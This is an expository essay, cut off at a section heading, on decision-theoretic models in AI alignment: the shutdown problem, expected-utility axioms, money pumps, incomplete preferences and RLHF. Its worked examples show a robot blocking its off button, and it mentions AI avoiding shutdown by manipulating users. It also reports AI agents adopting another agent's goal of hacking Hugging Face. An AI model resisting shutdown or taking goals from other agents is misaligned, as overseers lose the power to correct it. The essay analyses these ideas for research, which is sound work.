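# Formal models of agency and decision in AI alignment, and how philosophers assess them

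## What it means to turn questions about agency into mathematics

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers and users intend. Some of this research uses formal models, which are mathematical objects, such as a set of axioms, a game, a graph or a program, that represent ideas like choice, goal and agent. Researchers prove theorems about these objects and then draw conclusions about machines. Much of the mathematics comes from decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, which philosophers and economists have developed over the past century from older ideas. Philosophers have begun to examine what each model clarifies, what it distorts, and how far the mathematics supports the conclusions.

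One question is enough to show the method at work: will this machine let us switch it off?

### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley makes the question precise enough to treat mathematically by supposing a shutdown button and three available actions. The machine can leave the button alone (Leave), try to prevent a press (Prevent), or try to cause one (Cause). Each action has a probability that the button will be pressed at the next step, which is lower for Prevent than for Leave and higher for Cause than for Leave. These probabilities represent the machine's beliefs, so they can be wrong.

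A stock example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell is a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot estimates a 30 per cent chance that someone will press its off button if it leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it gets in the way, and 90 per cent if it invites the press. Each action is then a lottery, a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The robot has a preference between two lotteries if it ranks one above the other. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities.

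Say that carrying on with the job has utility 10 and shutdown has utility 0. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7. Getting in the way comes to 9. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore gets in the way, and it would give up as much as 2 units of utility to do so. Everything turns on the number for shutdown:

| Action | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 0 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 12 |
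|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.3 | 7 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Prevent | 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Cause | 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 11.8 |

At 12, the robot tries to press its own off switch. The value must be exactly 10 for the robot to have no reason to cause or prevent its shutdown, which gives a first hint of why Thornley's theorems about shutdown are discouraging.

The usual justification for these numbers is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. As the mathematician Lionel Levine states it in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), if an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then numbers can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the preferences determine the rest. If shutdown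 is 0 and a finished job is 10, and the robot is indifferent between a half-finished job and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the finished job and otherwise shutdown, then the half-finished job is worth 6. Utility in this sense summarises the robot's preferences and need not measure any quantity inside it.

### Acting step by step

The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly, such as a robot, is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each pair of state and action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

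Suppose the coffee robot earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs and nothing after shutdown, and nobody touches the button again after this decision. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing to run is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10, the figure used above. A discount factor of 0.5 gives future rewards less weight, so the sum is only 2, and the robot's gain from blocking the button drops from 2 to 0.4.

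Seemingly minor details of a formal model can have large effects. In a plain MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in, and at least one best policy never randomises. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) counts an agent as preferring one option to another only if it would choose that option every time. By this definition, an agent trained to perfection in an MDP may well have a preference between any two options, whereas Thornley wants agents to have no preference between options that differ in when shutdown occurs. In some environments that hide part of the state, however, every best policy randomises, so what the agent can see during training can affect which preferences it ends up with.

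The training process uses reward to score behaviour, whereas a utility function represents what the finished agent prefers. The two are easy to confuse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) lists reward functions among the AI field's equivalents of utility functions, and notes that AI researchers often use "utility function" and "goal" interchangeably. Confusing reward with utility is risky. Levine warns that agents often do not pursue their training reward, especially once they leave the training environment. Thornley's shutdown framework has no reward function because it describes an agent whose training is over.

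### Carnap's tests

Replacing the question "will it let us?" with "does Leave have the highest expected utility?" is an example of what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1950 description of the task as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one". Before starting, one specifies which use of the word to make exact. For example, the logician Alfred Tarski defined "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "true friend".

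The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists Carnap's four tests for the replacement. It should be similar enough to the old concept to serve the same uses, exact, fruitful, and, other things being equal, simple. A fruitful concept lets people state general laws or link it to theories that already work. All four are matters of degree, and a less similar concept can be the better choice if it does well on the other tests. For example, "fish" once covered whales, but biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful in their research. On this view, no explication is the correct one, though some are more useful than others for a given purpose.

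Thornley's version of the switch-off question is exact and simple enough to fit in a small table. It is also fruitful. Given a proof that certain conditions lead to button-meddling, engineers know that a safe agent must break at least one of them. Its weakness is its similarity to the ordinary idea of resisting shutdown. As Thornley points out in the 2025 paper, a machine that avoids shutdown by manipulating its user is resisting, while one that avoids it by satisfying its user is not. Both lower the chance of a press. A model that records only that chance can't distinguish them, because the difference depends on what people want, which the model leaves out.

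Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that to explicate a concept is "to change the subject" rather than to solve the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once the language is precise. His reply is partly persuasive here, since nobody building a robot needs the everyday meaning of "let" for its own sake. But people turned to the mathematics because they were worried about real machines and real off switches, so Strawson's objection still applies if the model fails to describe those.

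### Who does this work

In the 2010s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, made a research programme of turning philosophical questions into mathematics. Its 2013 essay *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* uses causality as a precedent. Philosophers wondered for centuries how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s, Judea Pearl and others turned part of the puzzle into a mathematics of graphs and probabilities, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data in seconds. MIRI hoped to take the design of a benevolent AI through the same steps. It acknowledged in the essay that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics than at turning mathematics into engineering, because they leave things out. The essay's example is Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of learning from experience that some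 sophisticated thinkers believed was complete but that falls short for subtle reasons.

In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that it was parting ways with its Agent Foundations team, which did this research. A network called AFFINE sought money for several of the team's former members but raised relatively little.

Computer scientists and mathematicians who study causality and reinforcement learning (training by reward) now do much of the technical work. Levine's survey, from September 2026, lists open problems to recruit more of them. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) uses causal models to define rival theories of choice exactly, though only for agents who each make a single yes-or-no decision independently of one another. Some researchers are unsure whether agency is a good way to think abstractly about AI at all. Vincent Conitzer's talk *Conceptual Research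 on AI Safety*, from Carnegie Mellon University, lists this among the questions for a workshop in December 2025.

Academic philosophers became involved through conferences. *Editorial to “Decision theory and the future of AI”* (Liu, Hartmann and Price, 2021) introduces a special issue of *Synthese* that grew out of a conference series begun in 2017 by centres in Cambridge and Munich. In 2025, *Philosophical Studies* published an issue of 22 papers, listed in the Dutch national library's Digitale Bibliotheek. Several of them deal with shutdown, expected utility or the pursuit of power. By July of that year, the journal was inviting papers for another issue, on superintelligent robots (Pattison, 2025, *July Edition*).

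### Describing, judging and building agents

These groups use the same mathematics, but not always for the same purpose. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* opens by separating three projects. Descriptive decision theory concerns how actual agents behave, and normative decision theory concerns how rational agents behave. Constructive decision theory, a branch that Thornley names and thinks is overdue for growth, concerns how we want artificial agents to behave and how to create agents that behave that way.

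The claim "agents maximise expected utility" means different things in descriptive, normative and design work. As a description of people, it faces contrary evidence. Naudé cites the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds in a pattern that no single set of probabilities can explain. A normative theorist can accept these results and reply that the subjects chose badly. For a machine designer, the questions are whether training can produce a maximiser and whether anyone should want one.

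Disputes arise when an argument shifts from one project to another without notice. Thornley's 2025 proposal calls for agents with gaps in their preferences. Critics point out that such agents can make a series of trades that leaves them paying for something they could have had for free. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers hold that this is irrational, since the agent's preferences then depend on what has already happened. Thornley replies that it matters little whether they are right, because the aim is to build a machine, and a machine can stick to a plan whether or not doing so is rational. This answers the charge of irrationality, but whether training will produce such a machine is a descriptive question that no argument about rationality settles.

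The opposite mistake is to infer a forecast from a norm, by arguing that a rational agent would act in a certain way, that advanced AI will be rational, and that advanced AI will therefore act that way. Levine connects the norm to the forecast by arguing that an agent with circular preferences will pay for trades that lead it back to where it started, and that competition may weed out such agents over time. That is a claim about markets and training, and it needs its own evidence. Arguments about functional decision theory, a proposal from MIRI, often have the same problem, because which choice is rational and which program to install are separate questions, and people can answer them differently without contradicting each other.

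### Three questions for any model

The evidence that alignment researchers offer includes preference axioms, facts about how humans value things, hypothetical cases, proofs in logic, small decision models, theorems based on counting goals, definitions tested on behaviour, and experiments. The same questions are worth asking about the model behind each kind of evidence.

Whether a formal model applies to an AI system depends on whether the system meets the model's assumptions. Thornley observes that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, almost certainly does not know that anyone could switch it off, so a model of an agent reasoning about its off button does not apply to it. Other assumptions fail more widely. Levine notes that exact maximisation of expected utility requires unlimited computing power, which no machine has. Whether systems meet an assumption can also change as they develop.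 Naudé argued in 2023 that expected utility theory confines AI to narrow "small worlds", where alignment may be a less urgent concern. But by May 2026, according to Levine's figures, AI systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours, so arguments that rely on AI systems being narrow need to be re-examined.

A formal term may not keep the meaning of the ordinary word. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) observes that "agent" in technical writing typically means a program that maps inputs to outputs, while companies describe their products as agents in the everyday sense of something that pursues goals on your behalf. "Alignment" also has a rich ordinary meaning and narrow technical stand-ins, such as a model of which answers people prefer. A technical sense does no harm if its author keeps to it, and Thornley explicitly says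 that "preference" is shorthand for behaviour. But by that definition, a person so torn between two job offers that they toss a coin also lacks a preference, and nobody would say that this person doesn't mind which job they get. A reader who learns that a machine "lacks a preference" about when it shuts down could easily take this to mean that it doesn't mind.

A theorem can be correct without implying the conclusion that people draw from it in English. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contends that many recent theorems about AI and power have this problem, because they prove something other than the catastrophic conclusion of the informal argument. Conitzer's talk reports a smaller case, a result that Ida Mattsson, Conitzer and others published in 2026. No assistant can help well-meaning people as much as possible, give ill-meaning people less help than that, and also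 give advice that does not depend on who is asking. For example, suppose one person wants to upset a coworker and asks for strategies, while another expects a coworker to try the same and asks what to look out for. The most useful answer to each is much the same list. If we insist on maximal help for well-meaning people, it follows that a safe assistant must know whom it is talking to. But the theorem does not rule out a safe assistant that holds back a little from everybody, and we would have to measure how much less useful that assistant would be to well-meaning people.

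## Do axioms of rational preference show that capable AI will maximise expected utility?

In the last section, we assumed that the coffee robot maximised expected utility. Many alignment researchers have thought this assumption unnecessary, because any sufficiently capable AI will maximise expected utility, whatever it wants. They argue that an agent that chooses in any other way will accept trades that are certain to leave it worse off. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) recounts, many of them went on to treat the alignment problem as the problem of aligning a maximiser. If they are right, we can learn something important about machines that nobody has built from a theorem and some common sense about bad trades.

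### What the theorem proves

A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent. A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) reads a preference as a disposition to choose, so for him A ≻ B means that the agent would pick A over B if it had the choice. The four axioms are as follows, with p and q strictly between 0 and 1.

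| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both) | The agent can compare any two lotteries |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences line up in order, as heights do |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C for some p and q | The agent will risk C for a good enough chance of A, but not for a poor enough one |
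| Independence | If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p and C | Mixing the same chance of C into both sides changes nothing |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function u assigns a number to each outcome such that A ≽ B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's.

The proof also shows how to find u. Take the best and worst outcomes, which for the coffee robot are a finished job and shutdown, and give them the values 1 and 0. The robot was indifferent between a half-finished job and a 60 per cent chance of a finished one, so the half-finished job is worth 0.6 on this scale. Continuity guarantees that such a point of indifference exists, because the robot takes the gamble when the chance of success is close enough to 1 and declines it when the chance is close enough to 0. Independence lets us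 replace the half-finished job with that gamble in any bigger lottery without changing how much the robot likes the bigger lottery. An even chance of a half-finished job or a finished one is therefore as good as a 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8 chance of a finished one. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to a single chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the robot prefers lotteries in which it is higher.

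If u represents the robot's preferences, the only other functions that do so are those of the form v = au + b, where a is positive and b is any number. Changing a changes the unit, and changing b moves the zero point. Doubling the last section's utilities of 0, 6 and 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 17 and 25. The 60 per cent gamble still matches the half-finished job, since 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 36 and 100, which keeps their order, but the gamble is now worth 60 and the half-finished job only 36. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, points out that preferences among sure things fix only the order of the numbers. The robot's preferences among gambles fix everything else except the zero point and the unit.

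All this is conditional on the axioms, and nothing in the theorem obliges an agent to satisfy them.

### Money pumps

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that agents that violate them can accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Imagine a trading program that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A. We offer it C for A and $1, then B for C and $1, and finally A for B and $1. It accepts each offer because it prefers the new item to the one it holds. The program now has A again but is $3 poorer, and it would lose another $3 each time we repeated the cycle.

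Philosophers and economists call a series of trades like this a money pump. The example assumes that the program's preferences stay fixed during the trades, that it wants to keep its money, and that it judges each offer without looking ahead to the next. A program that foresaw the whole series might refuse the first trade. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments*, the most thorough treatment of the subject, therefore carefully examines what an agent can foresee and how it may respond.

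### The argument, premise by premise

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro sketched the argument about AI in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed it from 2015 onwards. Bales, who notes that Yudkowsky's own views are more nuanced, gives a simple version that runs roughly like this:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that is certain to cost it something it values.
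2. Highly capable AI will not accept such trades.
3. So highly capable AI will satisfy all four axioms.
4. So, by the theorem, it will behave as if it maximises expected utility.

The last two steps follow from the first two. Bales adds that anyone who uses the argument must also assume that knowing its conclusion helps us predict what the AI will do. Without that assumption, the argument could be sound but useless.

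Bales rejects both premises and the further claim as they stand, but thinks that weaker versions of each may be true.

### Paying a penny to avoid any risk

The first premise has not been established for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate it. Consider an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, and will never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Suppose it also prefers A minus a penny to B. It then prefers A minus a penny to a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of A and a 10 per cent chance of C, so it will pay a penny to remove the risk of C. It will also pay a penny to remove a risk of 1 per cent, or of one in a billion.

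This is odd behaviour, but the agent gets something for its penny, so it has not suffered a sure loss. Bales calls it quasi-exploitation, and doubts that capable AI would necessarily avoid it. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might count suffering in proportion to the number of sufferers. It would then assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and pay a fixed price for any reduction in the chance of it, however small. This AI might still refuse a swindler who promised it an infinite benefit for £100, because the swindler is probably lying, and so there would probably be a better way to spend £100 on infinite benefits.

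One response is to drop continuity. Mathematicians have had formal models of agents without it since the 1950s, though these models constrain an agent's behaviour less. Another is to keep continuity as a simplification while acknowledging that nobody has justified it, an approach that Bales thinks worth taking seriously. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI needs utilities that violate continuity, so that some things can matter infinitely more than others.

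### The missing theorem

Thornley argued more generally in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if the agent could have followed another that was better by its own preferences. People who write about AI risk often refer to such theorems, but Von Neumann and Morgenstern's, for example, connects axioms to utility functions and does not cover dominated strategies. We need a separate argument that each axiom protects an agent from pursuing dominated strategies, and we can dispute the premises of those arguments.

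*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes a theorem from economics that connects money pumps with utility. A record of what a shopper bought at various prices contains no money pump if and only if there is a continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function U such that each purchase maximised U minus what the shopper paid. The theorem covers only a finite list of purchases and involves no lotteries, so U isn't an expected utility. And because the shopper always bought something, we can't tell from the record whether there were options the shopper couldn't compare.

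A common defence of completeness, that people must have preferences because they must choose in the end, has the same flaw. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), which despite its title is not about Thornley's project of designing agents, lists several reasons a comparison can fail, such as obscure options, too little time, or a calculation that takes too much effort. People who can't compare their options for these reasons still choose something. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, worried in 1954 about how to tell this condition from indifference. Decision theorists including Robert Aumann have since denied that rationality requires completeness.

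### Can anyone exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences?

Suppose an AI books holidays for a family that has not decided between the mountains and the sea. Let A be a mountain cabin for $490, A-minus the same cabin for $500, and B a flat on the coast. The AI prefers A to A-minus because it is cheaper, but it has no preference between A and B or between A-minus and B.

Philosophers call this a preferential gap, which is different from indifference. If the AI were indifferent between the flat and the $500 cabin, a $10 discount on the cabin would make the AI prefer the cabin. Here the discount makes no difference, because the AI has no way of weighing mountains against sea.

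Suppose the AI holds a booking for A, and someone offers to swap it for B. The AI does not prefer A to B, so it may accept. Someone then offers A-minus for B, and again it may accept. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with its original cabin at a price $10 higher, which is certainly worse than keeping the original booking.

In the first money pump, the program preferred to make each trade. Here the AI merely has no objection to trading, and it would lose nothing if it declined either offer. Discussing Gustafsson's treatment of completeness, Barrington (2023) observes in *Absolutist AI* that we can show at most that agents with gaps may pursue dominated strategies, not that they must. This also weakens Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms, because they assume completeness.

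Thornley blocks the loss with a simple rule that the AI never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the AI swapped A for B, it turned down A. A-minus is worse than A, so the AI refuses the second offer and keeps the flat. It can still accept a better flat, or go back to the $490 cabin if anyone offers it. An AI that had started with B and never turned down A could accept A-minus. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, which appeared in August 2023, formalises this idea and contains theorems showing that agents with gaps in their preferences can avoid such losses by following a rule of choice.

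The rule makes the AI's choice between B and A-minus depend on its past. This violates a principle Gustafsson accepts, that a rational choice depends only on what still lies ahead. The principle has some appeal, since the flat is just as nice whether or not the AI once had a cabin for $490, so the old booking seems irrelevant. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that if agents who break the principle can avoid sure losses without completing their preferences, the success of their rule is a reason to doubt that rationality requires the principle.

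Breaking it does make planning harder. The standard method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last decision and solves each one without regard to how the agent got there. An agent whose choices depend on its past can't rely on this method. But decades of work on agents that depart from expected utility suggests that the difficulty is manageable. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) treats the decision maker as successive selves who cooperate on a plan, and proposes tractable ways of computing such plans that also rule out money pumps.

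### The pressure to fill in the gaps

An agent that can block a particular series of trades may still have a reason to change its preferences. John Wentworth once thought there was nothing wrong with an agent that, given mushroom or anchovy pizza, always keeps whichever it already has. In *Why Not Subagents*, he and David Lorell retract this and argue that such an agent can do strictly better, even by its original preferences, if it commits to a more complete set.

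A variation on the holiday example shows how. Suppose the AI scores holidays on scenery and comfort, and prefers one holiday to another only if it expects a higher score on both. Tomorrow one of two offers will arrive, each equally likely. The first adds 10 points of scenery and takes away 1 point of comfort, and the second does the reverse. If the AI sticks with what it has whenever it lacks a preference, it will turn down whichever offer comes. But if it binds itself today to accept either, it can expect to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 points on each score. So it has a reason to bind itself, and once it has done so, it behaves in these cases like an agent that trades scenery against comfort at a fixed rate.

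The argument is clever but doesn't quite establish completeness. The AI can rule out refusing both offers because accepting both is better, and still have no exchange rate between scenery and comfort in other choices. Petersen accordingly denies that preference gaps force an agent into dominated strategies.

The argument also relies on the independence axiom. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes a principle called Negative Dominance, on which an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one possible outcome of the second. The principle seems hard to deny, yet an agent that respects it would not prefer to bind itself, because binding leads either to more scenery and less comfort or to more comfort and less scenery, and the AI prefers neither to what it has now. The paper proves that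 Negative Dominance is incompatible with independence for agents with gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, and it favours giving up independence. Wentworth and Lorell's argument would give an agent that did so no reason to bind itself, though the agent would violate two of the four axioms, completeness and independence.

A subtler worry is that as an agent turns down more options, more of its gaps may stop affecting its behaviour. Once the booking AI has turned down A, for example, it treats B and A-minus exactly as if it preferred B. Researchers call this trammelling. A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule does not prevent trammelling, and only moves it all to the start, when the agent settles on a plan. If this is correct, the agent avoids money pumps but may lose the open-mindedness that made gaps attractive to designers.

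Competition might also favour complete preferences. Levine suggested that agents who trade in circles lose out over time. But economists have found opposite effects. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites Laibson and Yariv (2007) on how competitive markets protect people whose preferences depart from expected utility, and von Widekind (2008), who found that such preferences can be stable under evolution.

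Developers might push their systems towards completeness without meaning to. When people compare AI answers to supply training data, they generally have to pick one, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* criticises this practice because it gives them no way to say that two answers are incomparable. An AI trained on such data might well end up with complete preferences because of how the comparisons were designed, not because of money pumps. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness does succeed when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, but does not defend the suspicion.

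### Would capable AI avoid every sure loss?

The second premise, that capable AI will not accept a sure loss, seems easier to accept. When Omohundro was writing, the usual argument was that an AI could rewrite its own code and would want to remove any weakness it found. Bales prefers to argue from the effort that goes into building AI. Developers work hard to make systems competent, better systems survive while others are abandoned, and AI increasingly helps with the work. If being open to exploitation makes a system less competent, this effort should remove that weakness.

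Company boards are a reason for doubt, because many of them vote even though companies face fierce competition. Suppose that on a board of three, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director can have orderly preferences, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, like the trading program. Yet companies have not abandoned voting. Bales infers that the danger is small in practice, or that voting has benefits that make up for it.

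Greater intelligence does not obviously lead to fewer violations of the axioms. Psychologists have observed that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. One possible reason is that a creature with a more detailed picture of the world has more preferences to keep consistent.

Bales then weighs up what an AI would gain and lose by being immune to this kind of exploitation. An AI loses nothing to a money pump unless someone runs it, and that person would have to know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. People who take advantage of others rarely use such an elaborate scheme. They usually lie, make threats, or use their greater knowledge of the stock market, and an AI that satisfied all four axioms could still fall for a fraud.

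Immunity has drawbacks as well. Teaching an AI finance might protect it better than putting the same effort into making its preferences consistent. Perfect consistency is also very hard to compute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that comply with the axioms, so it has to approximate. An AI can make the calculation easier by representing the world more crudely, but then it will miss things.

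A less obvious problem arises if one AI trains the next. Suppose the first has circular preferences, A over B, B over C, and C over A, and trains its successor to rank A first, B second, and C third. The successor will pay to get A instead of C. But the first AI prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor is paying for a worse outcome.

Nobody has quantified these gains and losses, so Bales's conclusion that the losses plausibly outweigh the gains is a judgement. The balance might be different for software because, as Bales mentions, an adversary with access to an AI's source code could find its exploitable preferences far more easily than a con artist could find a human's. It still seems reasonable to accept the weaker premise that pressure towards competence will push AI closer to satisfying the axioms than it would otherwise be, especially in situations that are common or where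 someone is likely to exploit it.

Barrington raises a different problem, which is that developers decide what counts as a loss. *Absolutist AI* proposes giving AI absolute constraints, such as a ban on killing, that no amount of good can outweigh. To avoid paralysis, the AI rounds small risks of breaking a constraint down to zero, then chooses by value among the options that remain tied. The resulting decision rule violates the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence. According to this principle, if you should choose an option given that some event happens, and also given that it doesn't, then you should choose it even when you don't know whether the event will happen.

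In Barrington's example, Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber comes up, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let a great many other people die. If an empty chamber comes up, pulling will only frighten Amber. Pulling would be wrong if Ronnie knew the chamber was loaded, because no number of lives saved justifies a killing. It would also be wrong if Ronnie knew the chamber was empty, because it would frighten Amber for nothing. But Ronnie doesn't know, a 1 per cent risk of killing rounds down to zero, and there may be many lives to save, so Ronnie should pull.

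No maximiser of expected value would reason like that. Barrington argues that training wouldn't turn an AI of this kind into a maximiser if developers reward the right thing. Consider a painkiller that will cure a patient's headache but has a 50 per cent chance of killing the patient. An ordinary trainer rewards the AI when the headache goes away and punishes it severely when the patient dies. Barrington's trainer punishes the AI for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers. An AI that learns from this has no incentive to give up its constraints, since doing so would always lower its reward.

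A defender of the original argument could answer that this AI is still a maximiser, and that its utility function assigns value to acts and risks as well as results. That may be so, but if we can describe an AI with absolute prohibitions as an expected utility maximiser, then we learn much less than we hoped from knowing that an AI is one.

### Everything maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018, building on an observation others had made, that any agent can be described as maximising expected utility. A utility function can assign 1 to every complete history of the world in which the agent acts at every step as it in fact would, and 0 to every other history. The agent maximises expected utility under this function, even if all it ever does is twitch.

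The trick also works on the trading program that lost $3 a lap, as Bales shows with an example about fruit and vegetables. We can say that the program wanted C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, and was willing to pay $1 each time to get what it wanted. Under this description, the program violates no axiom and loses nothing, since it got what it wanted at every stage. So we can't call the money pump a loss until we know what the program cares about, which is what the argument was meant to help us find out.

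If we could ask an agent to choose between any two lotteries, the axioms would rule out many patterns of answers. They also constrain behaviour if we assume that an agent cares only about snapshots of the world, such as what it owns at the end of the day. But the axioms don't include that assumption, and it is often false of people, who care whether a candidate won an election fairly as well as who holds office afterwards. If we let utilities attach to whole histories, every course of behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. Bales concludes that we can learn nothing about what an AI will do from the bare claim that it will act as if it maximises expected utility.

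Katja Grace replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021). Grace thinks the arguments reveal a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't prove that agents will behave this way. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best by giving those things consistent values and maximising the expected total, so an agent with any goals, however muddled, has a reason to make them consistent. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about outcomes, which a twitching robot does not.

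Other defenders appeal to training. Developers often score an AI by how things turn out, and an AI that traded in circles or twitched would score badly. A utility function over histories could make circular trading ideal, but an AI with that utility function would not get through training. This is the strongest case for predicting that AI will pursue outcomes, and recent events support it. Levine recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, after getting that goal from another AI agent rather than from a human.

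But the forecast rests on how developers train AI, and Shah objected only to deriving it from the axioms. Developers could also train AI differently. A company that followed Barrington's advice would score acts and risks as well as outcomes, and might get a different kind of agent.

### Testing a system we don't understand

Researchers can still use the axioms to test a system without assuming that it obeys them. They must first decide what counts as the same option on different occasions, or any inconsistency can be explained away, as with the trading program. One clear violation then shows that no utility function over those options fits all the system's choices. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* treats this as a matter of degree, and measures how far a shopper fell short of rationality by how much money someone could have pumped out of them. If the amount is zero, a utility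 function fits the shopper's recorded choices perfectly, and a few cents on a large budget might be close enough for many purposes.

Completeness needs a separate test, because a system that has to pick one of two options will always seem able to compare them. As with the $10 discount on the cabin, a tester can take two options between which the system goes back and forth, improve one slightly, and check whether the system now reliably chooses it. If it doesn't, it probably wasn't indifferent between the original two.

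If a system passes such tests over some range of choices, we have grounds to fit a utility function and predict its other choices in that range. The useful information then comes from the fitted function. Bales gives the example of an AI that gains 1 unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. Such an AI may have a use for all the computers it can get. An AI that only wanted to win its current game would have much less use for them, but the two could satisfy the axioms equally well. To say anything about the goals of future AI, we would have to argue from the methods developers now use, or perhaps from a general tendency of successful agents to have simple goals.

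For this reason Bales recommends using several models side by side, including expected utility theory, informal ideas about goals, game theory for dealings among people, institutions and AI systems, and perhaps predictive processing, a theory from cognitive science on which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds three kinds of analysis that don't start from the axioms. Researchers can study what particular training methods produce, ask which systems would thrive in a market or under evolution, or work out what an agent with limited computing power could feasibly do. The paper holds that the last of these is the most neglected, and that it keeps much of what is appealing about expected utility while requiring only what a machine could feasibly do.

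## Can human values be written as a utility or reward function?

Even if nothing forces an AI to maximise expected utility, its developers might want to give it a utility function that represents what people value. Much alignment research assumes that such a function exists. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues call this approach preferentist. On this view, people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences, a utility function can represent those preferences, and an AI serves a person well by maximising that function. An AI that serves many people should maximise some combination of their functions.

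Developers rely on this view when they train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a program gives each answer a score that helps predict the comparisons, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers with high scores. Since people are inconsistent, developers assume only that a person picks the better answer more often than the worse one. In the most common model, the chance of picking an option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's utility and β measures how reliable the person is. If β is 1, someone choosing between options worth 2 and 1 picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time. If β is 0, they pick each option half the time.

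This model treats mistakes as random, but psychologists have found that people err in systematic ways, for example by giving losses more weight than equal gains. We also can't work out what somebody wants from behaviour alone, as a later section explains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise further objections that would remain even if we knew everybody's preferences exactly.

### What a preference leaves out

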